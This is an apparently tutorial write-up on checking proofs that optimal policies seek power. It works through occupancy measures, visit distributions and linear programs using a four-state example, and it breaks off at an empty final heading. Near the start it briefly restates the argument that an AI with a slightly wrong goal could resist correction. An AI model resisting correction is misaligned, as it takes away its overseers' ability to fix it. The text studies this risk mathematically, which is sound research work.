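# Occupancy measures and linear programming in proofs that optimal policies seek power

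## What the power-seeking theorems claim, and the basics a checker needs

The power-seeking theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decision-making in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards). The agent moves from state to state by choosing actions, and it collects a reward in each state it visits. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep a range of options open. The paper calls this seeking power because it takes power to be the ability to achieve goals in general.

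The theorems bear on a dispute over instrumental convergence, the idea that some actions are useful for a wide range of goals. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the example of someone who must reach a randomly selected point on Earth as fast as possible and will probably begin by driving to the nearest airport. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had suggested that gaining power is convergent in this way. If they are right, an AI system with a slightly wrong goal could have reason to resist correction. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador doubted it, arguing that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so never acquired a survival instinct. The proofs assume an agent that acts optimally for its reward function, and they do not rely on a survival instinct. Any tendency they establish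 comes from the layout of the environment.

### The claim in words

An agent can choose between two actions. Suppose that, after relabeling some states, every future available after the first action matches one available after the second, and that the second action also allows another future that is the best one for some reward function. Then the second action is optimal for most reward functions, where "most" is counted over all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states.

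Turner gave an example on AXRP, Daniel Filan's interview podcast. Someone who wants several things from the grocery store can call a friend to ask for a lift, or call the same friend and end the friendship. Ending the friendship rules out the car journeys and changes nothing else. The options after ending the friendship therefore fit inside the options after asking for a lift, so asking for a lift tends to be optimal. This argument holds however much or little the agent cares about the future. But the fit has to be exact, a requirement Turner called delicate. If no relabelling of states places one set of futures inside the other, the theorem does not apply.

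A companion result covers agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the state they finally settle in, or the loop of states they end up repeating, matters. Turner illustrates this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but not its score. If a ghost catches the player now, the player is stuck on one final screen, while a player who survives can still reach many others. If a reward function makes the early death optimal, swapping the reward on that screen with the reward on the screen for dying at level 53 gives a reward function that makes survival optimal. Because there are many later screens to swap with, more reward functions make survival optimal than make early death optimal.

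Neither result covers every reward function. For example, Turner said on the podcast that a reward of 1 for dying and 0 for anything else makes immediate death optimal. Both results also concern optimal behaviour in a finite process whose current state the agent fully observes. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks are only partly observable and that learned behaviour is rarely optimal.

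### The four-state environment

Proofs that optimal policies seek power start from a rewardless MDP, which is a Markov decision process without a specified reward function. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

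All the calculations use the same example, which has four states, 0, l, h and y, and no randomness. The agent starts in 0. Going left takes it to l, where it stays forever. Going right takes it to h. At each step it can either stay in h or move to y, where it stays forever.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | l |
| 0 | right | h |
| l | stay | l |
| h | stay | h |
| h | move | y |
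| y | stay | y |

Each transition in the table has probability 1. A 1-cycle is a state the agent can stay in at every step, so l, h and y are 1-cycles. States l and y are also terminal, because the agent can never leave them. State h is not terminal, and it is the only state after the start where the agent still has a choice.

Swapping the labels l and h gives the symmetry that the theorem needs. It turns "go left and stay in l" into "go right and stay in h", which is one of the futures available after going right. Going right also lets the agent reach y. Turner and colleagues use a larger environment with the same feature. Its right-hand branch contains a counterpart of everything on the left, and the agent can also stay in a state on the right whose left-hand counterpart it has to leave.

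The paper uses a single list of actions for every state, whereas the table gives each state its own list, which could confuse a checker. One can convert the example by letting any missing action do the same as "stay". State 0 has no "stay", so its missing actions can do the same as "left" instead. This adds policies but no new behaviour, and Turner and colleagues draw several actions with the same consequence as a single arrow.

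### Policies, discounting and value

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it involves no randomness. The four-state environment has two choices at 0, two at h, and one each at l and y, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 stationary deterministic policies. The proofs consider only policies of this kind. This is enough because, in a finite process with discounting, some stationary deterministic policy always achieves the best attainable value.

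A reward function R attaches a number to each state. In the example it is a list of four numbers, R(0), R(l), R(h) and R(y). The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward that arrives after t steps has weight γ^t. At γ = 0.5 a reward three steps away has an eighth of its full weight, and at γ = 0.9 it still has about 73 per cent. The value of a policy from a starting state is the discounted total along the path s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the policy produces:

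V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

When transitions are random, V is the expected value of this sum. The starting state's reward has weight 1 whatever the agent does, so R(0) adds the same amount to every policy's value from state 0 and never affects whether left or right is better.

If the agent reaches l after one step and stays there forever, its discounted rewards from then on form the geometric series γR(l) + γ²R(l) + …, which sums to γR(l)/(1−γ). The table shows the calculations for the three possible courses from state 0 under the reward function with R(0) = 0, R(l) = 0.6, R(h) = 0 and R(y) = 1.

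| Course from state 0 | Value for any R | At γ = 0.5 | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, stay in l | R(0) + γR(l)/(1−γ) | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| right, stay in h | R(0) + γR(h)/(1−γ) | 0 | 0 |
| right, move to y, stay | R(0) + γR(h) + γ²R(y)/(1−γ) | 0.5 | 8.1 |

At γ = 0.5 the agent does best to go left and take the smaller reward a step sooner, but at γ = 0.9 it does better to wait for y. The optimal choice changes at γ = 0.6, where 0.6γ = γ². The 2019 text calls such a change an optimal policy shift. It proves that, as γ rises, the trajectories of two policies from the same state can switch order in value at most 2|S| − 2 times, where |S| is the number of states. This example has four states, so the limit is six, but the order switches only once. The result about keeping options open covers every γ from 0 to 1, with the two endpoints understood as limits, so a checker cannot test it at just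 one discount rate and has to keep γ as a variable in the algebra.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state, including states the policy never reaches. In the example with γ = 0.5, a policy that goes left at 0 but would stay in h is not optimal, because moving from h to y is worth more. An action is optimal in a state if at least one optimal policy takes it there. When two actions tie for best, both are optimal, so the count behind "most" has to treat ties carefully.

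### Why the environment comes first and the reward function second

With both the environment and the reward function fixed, we can work out what is optimal, but the answer applies only to that reward function. The table above gives the answer for one list of rewards, and another list could reverse it. If only l is rewarded, left is optimal at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, and if only y is rewarded, right is optimal at all of those rates. We can't tell from either example whether the environment itself favors one direction.

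Turner and colleagues met this problem in a small grid world from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. The textbook's reward function makes it optimal to avoid a certain terminal state. A sceptic can reply with a reward function that makes the same state the best destination, and then argue that talk of a general tendency is subjective. In the 2019 text, they responded by holding the grid fixed and letting the rewards vary. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and γ is close enough to 1 that raising it further doesn't change the optimal policies, then 10/11 of reward functions have optimal policies that avoid the state. The fraction comes from counting 1-cycles, which are states where the agent can remain. There are eleven, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, and only one is the state in question.

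The answer depends on how the rewards vary. The same text acknowledges that a tailored distribution could make any part of an environment look attractive, and it could prove little without assuming identical distributions across states. The later version drops that assumption. It compares each reward function, or each distribution over reward functions, with the versions produced by shuffling the states. Shuffling changes which states get which rewards but not the reward values, so nobody can guarantee the result by assigning high rewards to one branch.

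The count isolates the contribution of the transition table and does not model how engineers pick goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify a good reward function, and that some of the shuffled versions may be more likely in practice than others.

Small decisions about the table can therefore change the conclusion. Filan raised this on AXRP with the Pac-Man example. If the last screen shows the final position or the score, different games end in different states, and staying alive keeps many of those states reachable. If every game ends on the same screen, agents that maximise average reward need not tend to stay alive, and Turner agreed that the argument then fails. He suggested considering agents that discount the future only slightly instead. A checker should therefore write down the states and transitions before looking at any reward function, and not change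 them afterwards.

### How the paper's vocabulary changed

Different versions of the paper use different names for its central object, the vector that records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state. The term is "possibilities" in the second arXiv version, "visitation distributions" in a text under the 2019 title, and "visit distributions" in the later text. The 2019 text's "optimality measure" became "optimality probability", the chance that a randomly drawn reward function makes a given choice optimal.

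The mathematics also changed between versions. The 2019 text, by Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and Prasad Tadepalli, covers only environments without randomness, and its results on power-seeking concern the limit as γ approaches 1, which is why its title includes the word "farsighted". By 2021, Andrew Critch had joined as an author and the title had dropped that word. The later text allows random transitions and adds the result for every discount rate. The theorem numbers differ too. In the later preprint, the result about keeping options open is Proposition 6.9 and the one about average reward is Theorem 6.13, an earlier version of which appears as Theorem 19 in the 2019 text.

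### The order of a check

The checker first computes the visit distribution of each policy and groups these distributions into sets, one for each action at the fork. The checker then writes down the linear equations that every visit distribution satisfies and uses them to set up a linear program whose solutions are optimal policies. The next steps are to discard the distributions that are not uniquely optimal for any reward function, look for a relabelling of states that fits the smaller set inside the larger, and count reward functions. The case of long-run average reward needs a separate check, and so does the limit, as γ approaches 1, of POWER, the paper's measure of average attainable value.

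## Computing the visit distribution of a policy

In the four-state example, the value of each path from state 0 is a weighted sum of rewards. The weights depend on the path and the discount rate but not on the rewards. A policy's visit distribution is the vector of these weights, with one entry per state. Each entry is the expected number of visits to that state, where a visit at time t counts as γ^t.

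### From the definition to a closed form

Let e_s be the vector with a 1 in the entry for state s and 0 elsewhere. If the agent's position at time t is random, the expected value of this vector lists the probability of each state. Turner and colleagues define the visit distribution of a policy from s as

f(γ) = E[e_{s₀}] + γE[e_{s₁}] + γ²E[e_{s₂}] + …, for 0 ≤ γ < 1

To compute it, fix the policy. Each state then has a single probability distribution over next states, and these distributions form the columns of a matrix T. Multiplying by T moves the agent forward one step, so Te_s gives the state probabilities after one step and T^t e_s gives them after t steps. The definition becomes

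f(γ) = e_s + γTe_s + γ²T²e_s + …

The infinite sum has a closed form. Multiply a partial sum by I − γT, where I is the identity matrix, and all but two terms cancel:

(I − γT)(I + γT + … + γⁿTⁿ) = I − γⁿ⁺¹Tⁿ⁺¹

The entries of Tⁿ⁺¹ are probabilities and never exceed 1, while γⁿ⁺¹ shrinks to 0. The right-hand side therefore tends to I, which means that the infinite sum is the inverse of I − γT:

f(γ) = (I − γT)⁻¹e_s

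The argument fails at γ = 1, because the agent would visit a state infinitely many times if it stayed there forever. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), derives the same formula from the fact that no eigenvalue of T is larger than 1 in absolute value. If the starting state is random, a vector of starting probabilities replaces e_s.

### The three vectors of the example

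Nobody needs to invert a matrix by hand here, since solving (I − γT)f = e₀ gives the same answer. Under the policy that goes right and then moves to y, T is:

| | from 0 | from l | from h | from y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to l | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to h | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row gives one equation:

- f(0) = 1
- f(l) − γf(l) = 0
- f(h) − γf(0) = 0
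- f(y) − γf(h) − γf(y) = 0

The second equation makes f(l) zero, the third gives f(h) = γ, and the fourth then gives f(y) = γ²/(1−γ). The other policies work the same way. In the state order (0, l, h, y), the results are:

| Course from state 0 | Any γ below 1 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, stay in l | (1, γ/(1−γ), 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 9, 0, 0) |
| right, stay in h | (1, 0, γ/(1−γ), 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 9, 0) |
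| right, move to y, stay | (1, 0, γ, γ²/(1−γ)) | (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0, 0.9, 8.1) |

There are four policies but only three vectors, because the two policies that go left differ only at h, which neither of them reaches.

In an environment without randomness, a checker can compute the vector directly from the path instead of solving the equations. Every path eventually enters a loop. A state that the agent visits only once, at time t, gets γ^t. A state in a loop of k steps, first reached at time t, gets γ^t + γ^(t+k) + γ^(t+2k) + …, which equals γ^t/(1−γ^k). In the larger environment in the paper by Turner and colleagues, one policy alternates between two states forever. In its visit distribution, the first state gets 1/(1−γ²) and the second gets γ/(1−γ²).

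### Properties that the later proofs use

Every term in the defining sum is a probability times a power of γ, so no entry is negative and no entry falls as γ rises. Turner adds in the thesis that an entry rises strictly with γ if it takes any value other than 0 or 1 at some discount rate. An entry can equal 1 at one discount rate and still meet this condition. Under the policy that goes left, for example, the entry for l is 1 at γ = 1/2 but 9 at γ = 0.9.

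The entries of the visit distribution sum to 1/(1−γ) for any policy and starting state. The state probabilities at each time step t sum to 1 and are weighted by γᵗ, so the total is 1 + γ + γ² + …. This is 2 at γ = 1/2 and 10 at γ = 0.9.

Every entry is also a rational function of γ (a ratio of two polynomials), because Cramer's rule gives each entry of a linear system's solution as a ratio of determinants. The denominator is the determinant of I − γT, and the numerator is the determinant of the same matrix with the column for that entry's state replaced by e_s. The entries of both matrices are at most linear in γ, so both determinants are polynomials of degree at most |S|. The denominator is nonzero for γ below 1 because I − γT is invertible there. For state y under the policy that goes right and moves on, the rule gives γ²(1−γ)/(1−γ)², which simplifies to the γ²/(1−γ) in the table.

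The printed proof of this property (Lemma E.4 in Turner and colleagues) contains two slips. First, it writes the vector of values as (I − γT)⁻¹r, where r is the reward function as a column of numbers, but under the paper's convention for T the formula needs the transpose of T. In the example, the untransposed formula gives every policy the value R(0) from state 0, as if no later reward counted. Second, the proof applies Cramer's rule to the inverse matrix when it should use I − γT. The lemma is still true, by the argument above.

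The last property connects visit distributions to rewards. The expected reward at time t is the dot product of r with the state probabilities at time t. Adding these up with weights γ^t gives

V = f(γ)·r

The earlier reward function is 0.6 at l, 1 at y and 0 elsewhere. At γ = 1/2, going left has value (1, 1, 0, 0)·(0, 0.6, 0, 1) = 0.6, and going right and then moving on has value (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2)·(0, 0.6, 0, 1) = 0.5. Both match the values computed directly from the paths.

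Since f does not depend on r, value is linear in the rewards. If one policy does at least as well as another from some state under two reward functions, it also does so under their sum. For a fixed reward function, value is also a rational function of γ, so the values of two policies are equal either at every discount rate or at only finitely many. Their order can therefore switch only finitely many times. Turner argues in the thesis for giving more prominence to the view that the environment fixes the available vectors, and a reward function with a discount rate only ranks them.

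### Names and conventions

The entries of a visit distribution sum to 1/(1−γ), so despite its name it is not a probability distribution. Multiplying it by 1−γ normalises it into one. At γ = 1/2, the three normalised vectors are (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4).

The literature uses "occupancy measure" for both the unnormalised and normalised versions. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the term means the unnormalised count, which the paper proves sums to 1/(1−γ). In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), it means the normalised version, which sums to 1. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "measure" for the unnormalised version and "distribution" for the normalised one, but a reader of the power-seeking papers would expect the opposite. "State-visitation distribution" is also ambiguous. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For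 Economics* (2026) uses it for the normalised version, while the 2019 text on power-seeking uses "visitation distributions" for the unnormalised one.

Normalising all the vectors at a fixed discount rate keeps the ranking of policies the same, but the value formula becomes V = d·r/(1−γ), where d is the normalised vector. The sum of the unnormalised vector's entries grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so analyses of long-run average reward use the normalised vector.

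The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a matrix in which each row is the visit distribution, or discounted visit counts, for one starting state. *SR-Reward* (2025) shows that for a random start, the occupancy measure is the average of these rows weighted by the starting probabilities. Sources differ on when the counting begins. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives Dayan's matrix with the count starting at time 0, as in the definition here. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) starts from the next state and gives that state the full weight of 1, so its count equals (f − e_s)/γ. For the policy that goes right and moves on, at γ = 1/2, this count is (0, 0, 1, 1), while the visit distribution is (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2). Both vectors sum to 2, so the total cannot be used to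 check which convention a source follows. POWER, like the count that starts from the next state, leaves out the starting visit.

Turner and colleagues also use a matrix T whose columns sum to 1, whereas many authors use a matrix P whose rows sum to 1. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for instance, writes the successor representation as (I − γP)⁻¹ and relates it to the fundamental matrix in the theory of Markov chains. With P, the visit distribution from s is the row for s in this inverse, and the column for s lists the discounted visits to s from each possible start.

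A state-action occupancy measure has a separate count for each action in each state. For the policy that goes right and moves on, at γ = 1/2, the pair (0, right) gets 1, the pairs (h, move) and (y, stay) get 1/2 each, and all other pairs get 0. Summing over actions gives the visit distribution, but recovering the state-action measure from the visit distribution requires knowing the policy. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) divides each state's normalised weight equally among the actions. The paper proves that the result is a valid probability distribution over pairs, but it is not this policy's occupancy measure, because it gives (0, left) a weight of 1/4 and the policy never goes left. The power-seeking proofs attach rewards to states only, so the visit distribution is enough for computing values, but the linear program uses the state-action measure.

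Some work on occupancy measures does not use discounting. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Low and colleagues, 2024) uses episodes of fixed length and records the probability of each state-action pair separately at every time step. The probabilities sum to 1 at each step, and the formulas with 1/(1−γ) do not apply.

At a single discount rate γ, a visit distribution is a vector of numbers. The proofs use the set F(s), whose members are functions of γ that give these vectors. At γ = 0, all three functions in the example give (1, 0, 0, 0), because only the starting visit counts, but they are still three different members of F(0), where 0 is the starting state.

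### Checking a vector

Checking the total, the support and the one-step recursion catches most errors. The support is the set of states with positive entries. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, it must contain exactly the states that the policy can reach from the start, including the start, whose entry is at least 1. The table applies these checks at γ = 0.9 to the policy that goes right and moves on, for which the correct vector is (1, 0, 0.9, 8.1).

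| Error | Resulting vector | Total | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| normalising by mistake | (0.1, 0, 0.09, 0.81) | 1 | total |
| taking a column of (I − γP)⁻¹ in place of a row | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | total |
| counting from the next state | (0, 0, 1, 9) | 10 | support |
| staying in h | (1, 0, 9, 0) | 10 | support |
| exchanging the entries for h and y | (1, 0, 8.1, 0.9) | 10 | recursion |

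The last error would not show up at γ = 1/2, because the entries for h and y are then both 1/2. This value gives round numbers that are easy to work with by hand, but a checker should test the formulas at a second discount rate.

The visit distribution from s equals e_s plus γ times the expected visit distribution from the next state. This recursion is easiest to compute from the end of the path. At γ = 0.9, the vector from y is (0, 0, 0, 10). The vector from h is (0, 0, 1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0, 0, 10) = (0, 0, 1, 9), and the vector from 0 is (1, 0, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0, 1, 9) = (1, 0, 0.9, 8.1). A related equation, f = e_s + γTf, keeps the starting state fixed and leads to the flow constraints of the linear program.

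The recursion also handles random transitions. Suppose that going right led to h with probability 0.8 and to l with probability 0.2. The vector from l is (0, 10, 0, 0), so the vector from 0 would be

(1, 0, 0, 0) + 0.9 × [0.8 × (0, 0, 1, 9) + 0.2 × (0, 10, 0, 0)] = (1, 1.8, 0.72, 6.48)

Its total is again 10.

In the thesis, Turner uses the same recursion to prove that every state s has a visit distribution that no other starting state can produce. An agent that starts elsewhere takes at least one step to reach s, so its visits to s are discounted by at least one extra factor of γ. In the example at γ = 0.9, the largest possible count for y is 10 when the agent starts at y, 9 when it starts at h and 8.1 when it starts at 0.

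## Why the proofs compare sets of visit distributions and not policies

The theorem about keeping options open is about optimal policies, but its proof compares sets of visit distributions, one set for each action. Turner and colleagues write F(s) for the set of visit distributions that stationary deterministic policies produce from state s, and F(s | π(s) = a) for the subset produced by policies that take action a in s. In the four-state example, F(0) has three members, one from going left and two from going right.

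### Several policies share one visit distribution

Two of the example's four policies go left and two go right, so counting policies gives a tie. The tie arises because a policy must name an action for every state, including states it never reaches. The two left-going policies differ only at h, which they never reach from state 0, so they share one visit distribution from that state.

The number of policies also depends on how the modeller lists the actions. If every state has the same two actions, and both mean "stay" at l and y, there are 2⁴ = 16 policies. If all four action names are available in every state, and any action a state originally lacked acts as "left" at 0 and as "stay" elsewhere, there are 4⁴ = 256 policies, and three of the four actions at 0 go left.

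| List of actions | Policies going left | Policies going right | Distributions after left | Distributions after right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each state has its own | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| two in every state | 8 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| four in every state | 192 | 64 | 1 | 2 |

The agent can do the same things in all three versions, but the policy count changes from a tie to a three-to-one ratio in favour of left.

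Policy counts don't help compare states either, because there are four policies wherever the agent starts. The number of visit distributions varies, with three from 0, two from h, and one each from l and y. In the larger environment that Turner and colleagues use, every policy gives the same distribution from the terminal state. From one of the states on the right, there are three distributions, because the agent can stay, move to a neighbouring state and stay there, or alternate between the two forever.

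Showing that an action allows more visit distributions does not prove that it is optimal for most reward functions. Alternating, for example, is never strictly better than both of the other two courses, so it adds a distribution without making the action optimal for any additional reward function. The proof therefore has to match the members of the two sets.

The three members of F(0) differ at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. In general, two different functions of γ can agree at particular rates, which would make the number of distinct members depend on γ. Turner and colleagues rule this out for the distributions that matter most, the members of F(s) that are uniquely best for some reward function. Each of them differs from every other member at all of these rates (Lemma E.47).

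### Averaging policies and averaging distributions

Value is linear in the visit distribution, since V = f·r, but not in the policy, even if we allow random actions so that policies can be averaged.

Suppose the agent starts in h, and at each step it stays with probability p and otherwise moves to y. It is still in h after t steps with probability pᵗ, so its discounted visits to h sum to 1/(1−γp). Discounted visits to both states total 1/(1−γ), so the remainder are visits to y. The table compares p = 1/2 with tossing a coin once at the start to decide whether to stay forever or move immediately. Each pair gives the discounted visits to h and y, in that order.

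| Behaviour from h | γ = 1/2 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| always stay | (2, 0) | (10, 0) |
| move at once | (1, 1) | (1, 9) |
| toss a coin at every step | (4/3, 2/3) | (1.82, 8.18) |
| toss a coin once, at the start | (3/2, 1/2) | (5.5, 4.5) |

Tossing once gives the exact average of the two deterministic visit distributions. Tossing at every step gives more visits to y, because the agent keeps getting new chances to leave h and can never return once it leaves.

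Averaging the action probabilities of two policies can produce a policy whose value is outside the range of the original values. Suppose y has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0. One policy goes left from 0 and would move from h to y, while the other goes right and stays in h. Neither reaches y from 0, so both have value 0. If the agent instead chooses each policy's action with probability 1/2 at every step, it sometimes goes right and then moves to y. At γ = 1/2, its visit distribution, in the state order (0, l, h, y), is (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6), so its value is 1/6. The average of the two original visit distributions is (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0), which has value 0 because value is linear in the visit distribution.

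The proofs use linearity to determine which reward functions make one option better than another. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, going left beats going right and staying in h exactly when R(l) > R(h), and it beats going right and moving on exactly when R(l) > (1−γ)R(h) + γR(y). Both conditions are linear inequalities in the rewards. Two different visit distributions have equal value only when the rewards satisfy a linear equation, and Turner and colleagues show that a reward function drawn from a continuous distribution satisfies it with probability 0 (Lemma E.7). Proofs that used action probabilities would have to handle ratios such as 1/(1−γp) instead.

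### Relabelling states without a symmetric environment

A state permutation can rearrange the entries of any vector with one entry per state. Swapping l and h turns (1, γ/(1−γ), 0, 0), the distribution for going left, into (1, 0, γ/(1−γ), 0), the distribution for going right and staying in h. The one option on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right, and the matching argument requires only this of the two sets.

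The environment has no such symmetry. State l is terminal, but the agent can leave h for y. Swapping the two names in the transition table would produce a different environment, in which h is terminal and l leads to y. Any other relabelling that renames a state also changes the table, because state 0 is the only state the agent cannot stay in, h is the only other state with a choice, and y is the only state the agent can enter from h. A proof that requires a nontrivial symmetry of the whole environment therefore does not apply here.

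The swap does not always turn one policy into another. Applied to the policy that goes right and moves on, it would give a policy that goes left and then moves from l to y, but no action at l does that. The swap can still be applied to the policy's visit distribution, which gives (1, γ, 0, γ²/(1−γ)), a valid vector that no policy produces. The proof doesn't need this vector, because it only requires the swap to map the left-hand option's visit distributions into the other set. Anyone checking the proof must confirm that each required image belongs to that set, since a permutation always returns a vector, whether or not it is a member.

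If we compared policies, we would also have to relabel actions. To turn the left-going policy into a right-going one, we have to swap the actions "left" and "right" at 0 as well as the states l and h. Visit distributions do not include actions, so relabelling the states is enough.

### Why deterministic policies are enough

F(s) leaves out the infinitely many policies that randomise or depend on the agent's history. None of these offers a better future than the best member of F(s), because at any discount rate below 1, each produces a weighted average of the vectors in F(s), which is a point in their convex hull.

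The first step is to remove the dependence on history. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that for every policy in a finite process with discounting, some policy that looks only at the current state has the same state-action occupancy measure. This replacement may randomise. If μ(s, a) is the original policy's discounted count for taking action a in state s, and μ(s) is its count for the state, the replacement takes a in s with probability

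μ(s, a)/μ(s)

In their illustration, a single state has one action that loops and another that ends the episode. The policy loops a fixed number of times and then ends the episode, so it has to track how many times it has looped. A similar policy in the four-state example starts in h, stays exactly once and then moves to y. At γ = 1/2, staying has a discounted count of 1 and moving has a discounted count of 1/2, so the replacement policy stays with probability 1/(3/2) = 2/3 at each step. Its discounted visits to h sum to 1/(1 − 1/3) = 3/2. The original policy is in h at times 0 and 1, which also gives 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. Under both policies, the discounted visits to y sum to 1/2.

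In a finite process, the replacement policy has the same visit counts as the original. Transitions depend only on the current state and action, so under any policy the visits to a state equal its starting weight plus γ times the inflow from the counts μ(s, a). The replacement divides each state's visits among the actions in the same proportions as the original, so the original's state counts solve the replacement's equation f = e_s + γTf. That equation has only one solution, because I − γT is invertible, so these are also the replacement's state counts. In states with a count of 0, the replacement can take any action.

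The replacement policy depends on the discount rate. In the example, it stays in h with probability 1/(1+γ), which is 2/3 at γ = 1/2 but about 0.53 at γ = 0.9. The two policies also produce different paths, as Laroche and colleagues point out for their own example. The original policy always reaches y two steps after starting in h, while the replacement reaches it at a random time. The policies could have different values if the reward depended on the exact arrival time, but the power-seeking theorems use rewards that depend only on the state, and under every such reward function the two values are equal.

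The second step is to remove the randomisation, one state at a time. Suppose a policy takes action a with probability p and action b otherwise whenever it is in state x. Let f_a and f_b be the distributions it would have if it always took a or always took b there. Let β_a be the expected discount factor from taking a in x to the next return to x, counting 0 if the agent never returns, and define β_b in the same way. Adding up the visits between returns gives

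f = w f_a + (1−w) f_b, where w = p(1−β_a)/(1 − pβ_a − (1−p)β_b)

If the agent stays in h, it is back there after one step, so β = γ. If it moves, it never returns, so β = 0. With p = 1/2 and γ = 1/2, the weight on staying forever is 1/3, and the average (1/3)(2, 0) + (2/3)(1, 1) is (4/3, 2/3), which agrees with the table. Repeating this for every state where the policy randomises expresses its visit distribution as a weighted average of the visit distributions of deterministic policies. The linear program gives the same result geometrically, because the vertices of its feasible set come from deterministic policies.

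Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, prove a related result that also covers infinite state spaces. In their setting, the agent eventually enters a set of states where it stays and collects no more reward, and the chance that this takes more than n steps shrinks uniformly over all policies as n grows. Discounting fits this setting if we treat 1−γ as the probability that the process stops after each step. They show that, for any policy and any d bounded reward functions, a mixture of d + 1 deterministic stationary policies achieves the same d values. A single reward function therefore needs at most two policies. To match a whole visit distribution in the four-state example, we can use four reward functions, each rewarding one state, so five policies are enough. From state 0, three are enough because F(0) has only three members.

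A weighted average of values cannot exceed the largest of them, so adding the missing policies' visit distributions to F(s) would not change the optimal value for any reward function. An average of different vectors could tie for best but never be the unique best, because the vectors it averages would tie with it. Leaving the averages out also keeps F(s) finite, which matters because Turner and colleagues state their lemmas about maximising over vectors for finite sets.

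The argument does not extend directly to γ = 1. The theorem by Laroche and colleagues requires a finiteness condition, which fails when an agent stays in h forever because its visit count for h is infinite.

### Behaviour in states the agent never reaches

Merging policies that behave alike from one starting state discards information about what they would do in other states. An optimal policy has to achieve the highest value from every state, so a policy's visit distribution from state 0 is not enough to determine whether it is optimal. Turner and colleagues show in Lemma E.1 that, for γ strictly between 0 and 1, a policy is optimal if and only if its visit distribution is optimal from every state.

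The table shows the lemma applied at γ = 1/2 to the reward function that is 0.6 at l, 1 at y and 0 elsewhere. The value of starting at l is the same for all four policies, as is the value of starting at y.

| Choice at 0 | Choice at h | Value from 0 | Value from h | Optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | stay | 0.6 | 0 | no |
| left | move | 0.6 | 1 | yes |
| right | stay | 0 | 0 | no |
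| right | move | 0.5 | 1 | no |

The first two policies have the same distribution from 0, and it is the best one in F(0), but only the second policy is optimal.

Lemma E.37 translates statements about optimal policies into statements about vectors. For a set of visit distributions from s, the paper defines optimality probability as the chance that some policy producing a member of the set is optimal. The lemma replaces this with the chance that some member of the set has the highest value from s. The printed proof cites Lemma E.1 for this step, but that lemma shows only that an optimal policy's visit distribution from s is optimal. A checker still has to show the converse, that every optimal distribution from s comes from at least one fully optimal policy.

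The missing step is easy to supply. Any policy that produces the optimal distribution from s must already achieve the highest value in every state it reaches from s, since otherwise switching to a better policy on arrival would raise its value from s. In the states it never reaches, we can replace its actions with those of an optimal policy. The distribution from s stays the same, and the new policy is optimal everywhere. In the table, this replacement changes "stay" to "move" at h, which turns the first policy into the second.

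Lemma E.1 is also why some of the paper's bounds sum over all states. As γ varies with the reward function fixed, the set of optimal policies changes only when some visit distribution becomes or stops being optimal from some state. Turner and colleagues use this to bound the number of different optimal sets by (2|S| + 1) times the number of pairs of distributions, counted separately for each starting state (Lemma E.35). The example has three pairs from 0 and one from h, so the bound is 9 × 4 = 36. The reward function in the table has only three optimal sets, one below γ = 0.6, one at the tie and one above it. The proofs only need the number to be finite, because the optimal set must then stop changing as γ approaches 0 or 1.

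The proofs return to whole policies when the starting state is random. Suppose the agent starts in 0 or h with equal probability. All four policies now have different average distributions, because the choice at h always matters. If we could pick a distribution separately for each start, there would be 3 × 2 = 6 combinations, but a single policy can produce only four of them. For example, a policy cannot make the agent stay in h when it starts there but move on when it arrives from 0. This restriction does not lower the optimal value, because one deterministic policy is optimal from all states. With the rewards in the table, the best values from 0 and h are 0.6 and 1, which average 0.8, and the policy that goes left at 0 and moves on from h achieves both. Turner and colleagues use this fact in Lemma E.46 to compare the average POWER of the states that two actions might lead to.

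## Writing the Markov decision process as a linear program

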